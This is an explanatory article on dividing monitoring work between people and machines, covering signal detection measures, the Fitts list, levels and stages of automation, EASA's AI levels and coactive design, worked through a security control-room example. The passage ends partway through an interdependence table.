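# Levels and stages of automation in monitoring systems: dividing the work between people and machines

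## What a monitoring system does and how its performance is measured

A monitoring system is a combination of people, sensors and software that watches a process for rare events that need a response. Security control rooms, intensive-care wards, air traffic control centres and power stations depend on such systems, as do companies that monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A feed is a single stream that the system watches, such as a camera picture, a patient's heart trace or the log of one AI agent. The system's designers have to decide which parts of the work people do and which machines do. Engineers call this decision function allocation, and they and psychologists have argued about it since the early 1950s.

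### The chain and the people in it

Monitoring has four steps: collecting information, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting. Suppose that a camera records a fence at night. A person or program has to recognise the moving shape as a person rather than a fox, then choose between sending a guard, calling the police and doing nothing. If the choice is to send a guard, the guard then has to set out. Poor performance at one step undermines the steps after it. Nobody can recognise an intruder whom no camera recorded, and an intruder whom the software recognises perfectly still gets away if nobody chooses a response. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, named the steps information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. These are the stages of automation, and a machine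 can do nearly all of one stage and almost none of the next.

A person can enter this chain in several roles. The most familiar is continuous watching, in which the person looks directly at the feeds and has to notice the event unaided. In highly automated workplaces, the person is often watching another machine. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Two pilots and an observer were on the flight deck, but none of them noticed the change of mode, and the aircraft lost speed and struck the seawall.

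When a person's job is to answer alarms rather than watch continuously, software monitors the feeds and the person looks at one only when an alarm sounds. This leaves the rest of the shift free for other work. Sheridan describes the pressure to move air traffic controllers into this role and doubts that the change has no drawbacks. When an alarm sounds, the controller has to drop an unrelated task, look, understand the situation, decide what to do, and reach the aircraft by radio, and there may not be enough time.

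Later in the chain, a person can approve actions that the machine proposes, which is different from having a power of veto. The researchers Endsley and Kiris separated the two in a scale published in 1995. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the levels as follows: at one, the system selects the action and the human concurs, and at the next, the system selects and acts while the human can only veto. If the person does nothing, the action is stopped when it needs approval but goes ahead when the person has only a veto.

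The remaining role is auditing samples. The auditor checks some of the items after the fact, including items that raised no alarm. Auditing is usually too slow to stop an event in progress, but it uncovers events that raised no alarm, which a person who only answers alarms never sees. Many real jobs mix these roles in one shift, and the claim that "a human is in the loop" could refer to any of them.

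### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

An observer, whether a person or a program, interprets each item and either reports an event or stays silent. Reporting a real event is a hit, and staying silent about one is a miss. Reporting an event when none occurred is a false alarm, and staying silent in that case is a correct rejection. Two proportions summarize the observer's performance. The hit rate is the share of real events that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that the observer reports as events. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, so it doesn't need to be given separately.

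Neither proportion alone is a fair measure of skill. A guard who reports every clip has a hit rate of 100% but is useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to hearing and vision, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, each item leaves the observer with an impression of some strength, such as how loud a tone seemed, how familiar a word felt or how guilty a defendant looked. For a program, the impression is a score. Real events tend to produce higher values than non-events, but the two ranges overlap, so some non-events look more suspicious than some real events. The observer reports an event whenever the value passes a cut-off.

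That cut-off is the response criterion: how much evidence the observer requires before reporting. Sensitivity is the other part. It is how well the observer tells events from non-events, whatever the cut-off, and its usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average event and the average non-event in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a given proportion of the area under the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer who cannot tell events from non-events has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

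Stanislaw and Todorov's own example has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. The criterion has a measure too, called c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. Here it is −0.5. A negative c marks an observer who is quick to report, a positive c one who holds back, and zero one who leans neither way. Now let the same observer become more cautious, with no change in eyesight or attention:

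| Readiness to report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to report | 0.933 | 0.309 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Leans neither way | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Slow to report | 0.691 | 0.067 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The hit rate falls from 93% to 69%, but the observer is no worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. Hit rates can also mislead when used to compare observers. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university tutorial, calculates a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 for an observer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Ranking by hit rate alone would place that observer above the slow-to-report observer with the 69% hit rate, who is more sensitive.

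The distinction matters in practice because correcting a badly placed criterion, through new instructions or a new threshold in the software, does not improve poor sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which his profession found disturbing and mysterious. They disagreed partly because they required different amounts of evidence before calling an X-ray positive. Radiologists then received instructions to examine all the images once with a low criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

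The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the values for events and for non-events both follow normal curves with the same spread. An analyst cannot check this from plain yes-or-no reports but can from graded ones, such as confidence ratings from 1 to 6. With graded reports, the analyst can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for a series of criteria and measure the area under the resulting curve. That area runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It equals the share of trials on which the observer would pick out the real event if shown one event and one non-event side by side. For the observer in the table, it is 0.92.

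Caution is also needed when a test has few events, as is common where events are rare. An observer who catches five out of five has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One standard correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of events and non-events, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. Stanislaw and Todorov judge that this works reasonably well. Even with the correction, a d′ based on five events is unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place.

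The hit rate and the false-alarm rate also do not show how common the events are, since the first is calculated only from real events and the second only from non-events. The base rate is the share of all items that are events of the kind sought. It matters a great deal to people who have to answer alarms, because alarm precision, the share of alarms that point to a real event, depends on the base rate as well as on the observer's hit and false-alarm rates.

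In a hypothetical example, a control room receives 200 feeds. Software cuts them into 10,000 short clips a day, 50 from each feed. Ten of those clips show a real incident, so the base rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

### Where function allocation began

The first systematic attempt to divide such work between people and machines came from air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began to plan research for the Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body that was preparing a new control system. They had to guess what human controllers would do in it. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered four possibilities: full automation with no human operators, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain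 critical functions, and control by people whom machines supply with better data and displays. To choose among these, they compared in general terms what people and machines are good at. They produced a list of eleven abilities, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpassed people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
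| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurement, but Fitts and colleagues admitted that others were "little better than informed opinions". For detection, they cited the human eye, which can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. For pattern perception, they noted that people recognise their own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, and that engineers had built no instrument as versatile. For the entries favouring machines, they described a person doing demanding mental work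 as a "one-channel computer" who can attend to only one problem at a time.

They also wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and much of the left-hand column no longer holds. Sheridan calls the list "well out of date" because modern sensors and computers clearly exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to humans. de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 people from 103 countries, recruited online. The respondents considered machines superior in detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that Fitts had credited to people. The survey collected opinions and did not compare the measured performance of machines and people.

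Machines have also gained ground in induction. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason from a mass of observations to a general principle. That statement is no longer true, at least in its absolute form, because machine learning programs extract general rules from examples. It is harder to compare people and machines on improvisation and judgment. A survey from 2015 is too old to settle who is ahead in either, and "judgment" may be too loose a word to test. The right-hand column has needed no such revision, because machines have only extended their lead in speed, routine work and computation.

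The Fitts list is old, but it left behind a method for dividing work between people and machines. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists start from the goal of a system and work backwards to the conditions it requires. For each subgoal, they predict whether automation or a person would meet it more reliably and more cheaply. HFES says that people usually do the functions assigned to them best with machine help in sensing, processing and display. Such shared functions are hard to place in a two-column list that assigns each function to either people or machines, and critics have also raised other objections to the Fitts list.

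There are three views on what a designer should do instead. Parasuraman and colleagues still ask, as Fitts did, how to divide work between people and machines, but in finer detail. They propose that the designer set a level of automation for each stage of the chain, meaning how much of that stage the machine does, from none of it to all of it without telling the person. For example, a designer might fully automate data collection in a control room and leave the choice of response largely to the staff.

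Others think designers should focus on how people and machines coordinate rather than on how to divide the work between them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as components of a larger machine. They argue that the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to regard as a fault, makes up for mismatches between a design and the conditions in which it is used.

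Another view is that the designer should decide, before either of these, whether a person should be watching at all. Hollnagel and Dekker recall the irony, pointed out by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The worry is as old as the Fitts list. Fitts and colleagues concluded, partly from Norman Mackworth's experiments on prolonged watching, that people are poor monitors. They proposed that machines should instead monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted their report, expected readers to dispute this, but wrote in his foreword that research could settle the matter.

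## The case for allocating work by stage and level

A designer who keeps a person in the system still has to decide how much of the work the machine does. The word "automated" is too vague to specify this. Two companies could both call their control rooms automated, even if the software in one only sorts camera pictures and the software in the other also sends out guards. The stages and levels of Parasuraman and colleagues allow a more exact description.

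### Ten levels of automation

The idea of levels is older than the idea of stages. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which carry cameras and mechanical arms and which an operator directs from a distance. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to do part of the job. At their laboratory, an operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut and then leave the computer to repeat them until the nut came free. That is neither manual control nor full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked the possible arrangements on a scale of ten levels:

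| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision that the person has already made | The whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Works out the options and recommends one | Choosing, with freedom to ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not doing it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
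| 6 | Selects an action, announces it in good time and then carries it out | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know | Nothing, unless a report comes |
| 10 | Judges whether to do the job at all, does it, and judges whether to report | Nothing, unless a report comes |

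In the example of the camera at the fence, the software lists the possible responses at level 2, and at level 3 or 4 it suggests one of them, such as sending a guard. At level 5 it needs approval to send the guard, and at level 6 the staff can only veto the decision. From level 7 upwards, the staff find out after the guard has been sent, or not at all.

Later versions of the list differ in small ways from the 1978 original. In the original, the computer could carry out the action even at level 1, if a person had decided on it. A 2020 presentation at GSAW, a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, describes level 1 as a person doing the entire task with no automation. Parasuraman and colleagues describe level 1 the same way. In their version, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4.

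The scale is mainly about decisions. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in whether the action needs a person's consent, and levels 7 to 10 mainly in what the person is told afterwards. No level describes how the machine collects or interprets data. Suppose that the staff of one control room watch 200 raw feeds, while in another room software hides 99% of the recordings and ranks the rest. People choose every response in both rooms, so both are at level 1, but the jobs and the likely mistakes are very different. A guard in the first room may overlook an intruder who is on the screen, while a guard in the second may miss one because the software hid the recording.

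### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, kept the ten levels for the choice of action and gave the other stages their own scales. They took the stages from a simple model of how people handle information. They admitted that the model was a gross simplification, since the steps overlap in real people, but they needed only a division that was good enough for design.

At a low level of **information acquisition**, the machine moves the sensors, as when a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern or a camera pans along a fence on a timer. At a moderate level, it also ranks the incoming information by priority or highlights part of it. At a high level, it filters the information, so the person receives only selected items. Highlighting leaves everything else visible, so a person who distrusts the highlight can look elsewhere, but filtering removes that option unless the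 designer provides access to the raw recordings.

At a low level of **information analysis**, the machine extrapolates. A cockpit display, for example, can project the path of a nearby aircraft a few minutes ahead. At a higher level, the machine combines several variables into one value. Control-room software might use a moving object's shape, speed and position, along with the time of night, to score how likely it is to be an intruder. At a still higher level, programs summarise a situation and adapt the summary to what the person is doing.

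For **decision selection**, the ten levels apply directly. Parasuraman and colleagues give two examples of systems for aircraft that are about to hit the ground. A warning system in airliners recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore, so it is at level 4. A system for combat aircraft takes control if the pilot does not respond, so it is at level 7.

Unlike analysis, a decision requires assumptions about what the outcomes are worth. A program can estimate that a shape is an intruder with probability *p* without anybody having said how bad a burglary is. A program that sends guards cannot work that way. If a trip costs *C* and a guard who arrives in time prevents a loss of *L*, sending one pays on average when

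*p* × *L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / *L*

If sending a guard costs £50 and can prevent a £5,000 loss, the software should send one whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. Somebody has to supply both figures, and a person who reads only the software's recommendation may never learn what they were.

With little automation of **action implementation**, the operator looks up the guard's number, calls and describes the place. At a higher level, one key press sends the guard a map and a picture. Air traffic controllers likewise transfer an aircraft to the next sector with a single key press instead of a series of manual steps. The controller still makes the decision, and the automation only saves the work of carrying it out.

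A system therefore has a separate level of automation for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It has high automation of acquisition, analysis and decision selection but low automation of action, so a person controls the launch. A single number for the whole system would not show this human control, which is presumably the feature its designers cared about most.

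The stages can overlap. Parasuraman and colleagues count filtering as acquisition, but software can hardly filter clips for signs of an intruder without analysing them first. Two designers could reasonably assign the same product's filtering to different stages, which does little harm as long as each says what the software does.

### The design procedure

The profile describes a system. To choose one, Parasuraman and colleagues propose a procedure with five steps:

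1. Choose the type of automation, meaning the stage or stages that the machine will support.
2. Choose a provisional level for each of those stages.
3. Test the choice against the primary criteria, which concern its effects on the people in the system.
4. Test what survives against the secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation and the cost of wrong outcomes.
5. Revise the types and levels, and repeat the tests until the design holds up.

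There are four primary criteria. The most obvious is mental workload, since people often automate to reduce it, but a system that is awkward to set up can add work at the busiest moment. The second is situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the monitored process and what it will do next. It tends to suffer when a machine makes the decisions, because people are less likely to notice changes they did not make themselves. The third is complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It is a particular danger when the automation is very reliable but not perfect, and when people have other tasks to do. The fourth is loss of skill. People who stop making a kind of decision get worse at it, and they may need to make it when the machine fails.

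These criteria can set both a lower and an upper limit on the level of automation. For example, if researchers find that people and machine together do better at level 4 than with manual control, but worse above level 6, the designer has a range from 4 to 6. The secondary criteria then narrow that range.

Reliability comes first among these because the benefits for workload and situation awareness depend on it. An unreliable aid gives its user the extra job of checking it. Reliability figures also deserve some suspicion. Software can fail because a component breaks down, because its designers made a mistake, or because conditions in use differ from those they assumed. Tests under the assumed conditions will not reveal this last kind of failure.

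Parasuraman and colleagues assess the consequences of wrong outcomes using a standard definition of risk, the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. When the risk is low, a person who has lost track of the situation does little damage, so the designer can automate the decision to a high level. Not doing so may be a mistake, since a person who has to approve hundreds of trivial decisions has less attention left for the important ones. When the risk is high, the level should usually be lower, except in an emergency where a person could not react in time. If certain faults develop in a nuclear reactor, for example, the control rods drop into the core automatically.

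The results of this procedure depend heavily on its inputs. It has no formula for weighing a lighter workload against a loss of skill, and Parasuraman and colleagues present it only as a guide. The case for it is modest but, within its limits, quite strong. A designer who follows it has to specify which work the machine takes over, how that affects the people who remain, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. An argument over whether to "automate the control room" can easily overlook these questions.

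Parasuraman and colleagues apply the framework to future air traffic control and arrive at definite limits:

- **Acquisition and analysis:** high levels are acceptable if the system proves reliable.
- **Decisions with low risk:** high levels are acceptable.
- **All other decisions:** the computer may suggest a preferred option but not carry it out, which is level 4.
- **Actions:** if designers nevertheless automate a risky decision to a high level, they should keep the action at a moderate level, so that a person does part of the work of carrying it out.

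Suppose two aircraft are on converging paths. Under these limits, the computer can find the conflict, predict when it will happen and propose a turn, but the controller has to choose the turn. The limit on actions is a second safeguard, because a controller who has to give the instruction personally has one more chance to notice that it is wrong. The value of that chance depends on whether people in this position really check, which cannot be determined from the procedure.

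### Two designs for a control room

The control room with 10,000 clips a day can serve as a test. Ten of the clips show a real incident. Assume that the software detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of the remaining 9,990 clips, which is about 100. It then selects about 109 clips a day. The designer is considering two profiles:

| Stage | Screening design | Dispatch design |
|---|---|---|
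| Information acquisition | High: records all feeds and shows only selected clips | High: the same |
| Information analysis | High: scores every clip and ranks the selected ones | High: the same |
| Decision selection | None: a person chooses the response | High: sends a guard to every selected clip and informs the staff (level 7) |
| Action implementation | Low: a person calls the guard | High: transmits the order, the place and the picture |

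**Workload.** If a person needs ten seconds per clip, reviewing all 10,000 takes almost 28 hours a day, which would occupy three to four people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 109 takes about 18 minutes. The dispatch design saves those 18 minutes too, but most of the time saved comes from the earlier stages. It also sends guards on 109 trips a day instead of nine.

**Situation awareness.** In both designs, the staff no longer see the 9,891 clips the software holds back, so they lose their sense of what an ordinary night looks like. They still examine every suspected incident before responding in the screening design. In the dispatch design, they are told of a decision the software has already made, and may learn what happened only when the guard reports back.

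**Complacency.** One incident a day is among the hidden clips, and staff who trust the screening have no reason to look for it. The designer could have them check 100 hidden clips at random each day. Since only one of the 9,891 hidden clips shows an incident, they would find a missed incident about every 99 days. Over the years, these checks would show that the software misses incidents, but they would be nearly useless for catching a particular burglar. In the dispatch design, staff could also become complacent about false alarms, because nobody has to look at a clip before the guard leaves.

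When software screens the clips, staff still practise judging suspicious ones and choosing responses, though they see few ordinary clips. With automatic dispatch, they would practise neither. If the software then broke down, they would have to review 10,000 clips and choose every response themselves.

The primary criteria favour screening but don't rule out automatic dispatch, and the secondary criteria make the comparison closer. About 100 of the 109 trips are unnecessary. At £50 each, they cost £5,000 a day, which equals the loss from one incident that a guard fails to stop. A person who examined the clips first and judged them correctly would avoid all of these trips, but the delay and the person's mistakes could also cause guards to fail to stop some incidents. Leaving aside the wages for the 18 minutes, screening is cheaper only if it causes fewer than one such failure a day.

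So the choice depends on a number the designer can measure in a trial. It also depends on whether guards still hurry after 100 pointless trips, which the calculation leaves out.

The last step of the procedure is revision, and both designs could improve. The screening design could keep the hidden clips available, so that a guard who sees something odd can check what the same camera recorded earlier. It could also place the call to the guard, since that raises only the level of action. In the dispatch design, the software could switch on the floodlight at level 7 and only recommend a guard at level 4. Switching on the light costs almost nothing, and 100 needless flashes a day may disturb the foxes but do little other harm. This division follows the limits for air traffic control, which allow high automation for low-risk decisions and only a recommendation for the rest. The person's delay also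 matters less if the light has already driven the intruder off.

### Degree of automation

Researchers who want to know whether more automation does harm need a way of saying which of two systems has more of it. A profile has four levels, so this is not always obvious. Christopher Wickens, the third author of the 2000 paper, and other researchers therefore combined stage and level in a single ranking, the degree of automation. Three rules produce it:

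- Within one stage, a higher level is a higher degree. Software that sends a guard unless somebody objects has a higher degree than software that waits for approval.
- At the same level, automation of a later stage is a higher degree. Software that does half the work of choosing a response has a higher degree than software that does half the work of interpreting the clips.
- Automation of an additional stage is a higher degree, if everything else stays the same. The dispatch design therefore ranks above the screening design, because it does the same filtering and scoring and then decides and acts as well.

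The rules cannot rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one. In a third possible design for the control room, the staff would watch all the clips without help, and the software would suggest a response when they reported an incident. This design has no automation of analysis and a moderate level of automation for decision selection, while the screening design has a high level for analysis and none for decisions. Neither has the higher degree of automation, because there is no way to convert steps of analysis into steps of decision selection. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order.

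The rule about later stages has a similar weakness, because it assumes that levels at different stages are comparable. They clearly are at the extremes, where the machine does nothing or everything, but it is much less clear what "half the work" of analysis would be. The rule also assumes that automation takes more away from people as it moves closer to the action. This is plausible, since a person can still correct a bad ranking but cannot call back a guard who has already arrived. For some systems, however, one could argue the opposite, because a person can reject a bad recommendation after looking at the clip but cannot reject a filter's mistake if the clip never appears.

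The ranking is useful chiefly because it allows a prediction. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, connects it to a trade-off model in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Experimenters have tested this claim directly. Wickens also responds to the engineer David Kaber, who had questioned how much the concept helps designers, by arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. For the control room, the trade-off would mean that automatic dispatch works better on ordinary nights and worse on nights when the software fails. The designer would still have to estimate how often it fails.

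### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Kaber had earlier developed a taxonomy with the psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they objected to the habit of assigning each task to either a person or a machine. They sought intermediate levels that would keep the operator involved and so make it easier for people to take over when automation fails.

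They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. A person, a computer or both together can do each of these. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible combinations, from which Endsley and Kaber chose ten and gave them names. Four of them show how the scheme works:

| Name | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
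| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Decision support and the rigid system differ in one cell. In both, the person makes the selection, but in a rigid system the person can choose only from the computer's list. Parasuraman and colleagues treat making the list and choosing from it as parts of one stage, so the difference is easier to miss in their framework. It can matter a good deal, because a controller whose software offers three routes through a storm may know of a fourth that a rigid system would not let them use.

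Endsley and Kaber combine sensing and interpretation under monitoring. Losing that distinction is a serious problem for a control room, where the hard part is finding ten clips among 10,000 and the possible responses are few. The stages of Parasuraman and colleagues fit that work better. Endsley and Kaber's scheme suits work in which the operator already knows the situation and has to think of a response.

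### How a regulator uses the same distinctions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts artificial intelligence by similar functions. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur in September, distinguishes four levels, from information automation in the background to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Its terms for the lower levels, "information acquisition", "analysis" and "decision-making", are nearly those of the four stages. The sub-levels come from the agency's concept paper of March 2024, in which EASA explains who decides and who acts at each. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of the 2026 draft, lists the same sub-levels, so the scheme now looks like this:

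| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives and understands | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person to choose a decision or an action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions that serve the person's goal | Oversees, and can override at any time |
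| 2B | Does so as a partner that shares the goal | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Is not involved |

EASA's rules do not apply to a security control room, but the two designs are easy to place on its scale. The screening design would be at level 1A, or at 1B if it also recommended a response. The dispatch design would be at level 2 if the staff supervised every order and could cancel it, at 3A if they watched from a distance, and at 3B if nobody watched. The same software could be at any of these three levels, so the distinction between levels 2 and 3 depends more on how much authority the system has and how closely a person oversees it than on which stages the machine performs.

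The scale also assigns each application a single level, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues assign it four. Two applications at level 2 could differ greatly in how much information they filter before the person sees it, and a pilot or controller who oversees such a system can judge its actions only by the information that remains. EASA appears to recognize that a level alone is insufficient. In its paper for the conference, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

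The agency treats the consequences of wrong outcomes separately, assigning each system an assurance level according to how critical it is to safety and requiring more evidence for the more critical ones. In 2024 EASA said that it would initially accept no machine learning in the two most critical classes of aircraft component, and would restrict programs that learn from unlabelled data to still less critical components. The 2026 conference paper adds that a tool needs formal qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification by people or other systems, but may not need it if they verify all of the output. This rule resembles the advice of Parasuraman and colleagues to allow high automation of analysis and be stricter where an error would lead directly to action, but EASA's rule also covers tools that only supply information.

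Most of this is still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which covers levels 1 and 2 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A new, non-binding draft of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, covers level 3. In the accompanying notice, EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August and described operations in which the human user may be present only remotely or not at all.

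The draft has to reconcile such operations with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two arrangements that the draft proposes for this purpose. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system replaces the human monitor.

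## The case for designing coordination instead of choosing levels

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object that the framework of stages and levels starts from the wrong question, namely which work the machine should take over. MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list and its descendants. The objection applies to any method that divides a job into parts and assigns some of them to a machine.

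### Automation changes the work that people keep

Such methods assume substitution, meaning that the machine takes over part of the work and the rest stays the same. Dekker and Woods reject this assumption and argue that the important effects of automation are qualitative. People have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine, and a list of who does what cannot show these changes.

Cook and Woods studied anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. As Hollnagel and Dekker retell it, the teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only after an elaborate workaround. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned channels to a window with a fixed scale and called up that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had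 to rebuild it every time. A designer could truthfully say that the equipment automated the collection and display of blood pressure, but that description would leave out the set-up work, which existed only because of the equipment.

The same can happen in the control room with 10,000 clips a day. The screening design gives the staff fewer clips to judge, but it also changes the kind of judging they do, because one clip in 12 now shows an incident instead of one in 1,000. The staff also take on work that nobody did before, such as learning what the software tends to select and noticing when a dirty lens has changed its scores. Kaliardos (2022), who works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly argues in *Enough Fluff* that automating a task does not eliminate human error but shifts it, often to where the consequences are worse.

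The charge of substitution is partly unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, because their primary criteria, such as workload and loss of skill, all concern what happens to the people who remain. Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel also complained that concepts such as situation awareness are folk ideas that no experiment could refute. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers measure situation awareness, workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. They also complained that the critics had caricatured their framework.

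The reply answers the charge of vagueness fairly well. But designers can only use the criteria to evaluate an allocation they have already chosen, and the criteria give little help in discovering what new work it will create. From a workload score, the designer might have learned that something was wrong in the operating theatre, but not that the teams needed a window with a fixed scale.

### Data that designers do not have

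In 1985, Price wrote that function allocation methods need large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he concluded. Jamieson and Skraaning quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think that he has been proved right. They have spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, including nuclear plants, and say that the standard models rarely predicted the results.

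The designer of the control room needs to know how often the staff will recognise an incident among the clips this software selects, after they have had months to get used to it. A hit rate from students who spent an hour on unfiltered clips is a poor substitute, yet most of the published evidence on levels is of roughly this kind. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in one influential meta-analysis included participants who were not students.

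Price's doubt is a strong objection to looking up the right level in a handbook, but a much weaker one to building two prototypes and comparing them, which the procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues allows. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves recommend learning from prototypes and realistic experiments, so the two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests.

Jordan raised a deeper doubt in 1963. He suspected that function allocation was at a dead end because of "the use of faulty concepts" rather than a lack of facts. He thought people and machines complement each other, so comparing them on a common scale is a mistake. If he was right, more data will not help. David Kaber, by contrast, wants more detailed levels, with a description of how people respond to each, and expects these to give better predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason why refining a concept that predicts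 badly should make it predict well. Argument alone can hardly settle this. Jordan's suspicion becomes more plausible if predictions based on levels keep failing in realistic work, and less plausible if they succeed.

### Interdependence analysis

Dekker and Woods propose a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" The question is little more than a slogan by itself, but Christoffersen and Woods (2002) made it more specific in *How to make automated systems team players*. They wanted designers to ensure from the beginning that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can redirect it when they see a need.

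Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, together with Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, developed this into a method for designing robots, which they published in 2014 as Coactive Design. It has three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
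- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, for example by giving an instruction, a warning or a correction.

The requirements apply in both directions. Software that selects clips may need to know, for example, whether the operator has opened the last one.

The designer works out what a particular system needs by drawing up an interdependence table. The table breaks a task into parts and records whether each party can do a part alone, can do it with less than full reliability, can only contribute, or cannot help at all. Dependence is hard if the task fails unless one party helps the other, and soft if help would make the work faster or more reliable, in which case the designer can decide whether to support it. For each dependence worth supporting, the designer then writes down who has to observe, predict or direct what. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy has an entry "both"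 for work that person and computer share, and interdependence analysis is largely an attempt to specify what that sharing involves.

### Confirming an intruder

In the screening design, the operator has to confirm whether a selected clip shows an intruder. A small table for this task might look as follows:

| Part of the task | Software | Operator | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
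| Find the moving shape | Can do it alone | Can do it, but more slowly | The software marks the shape in the picture (observability) |
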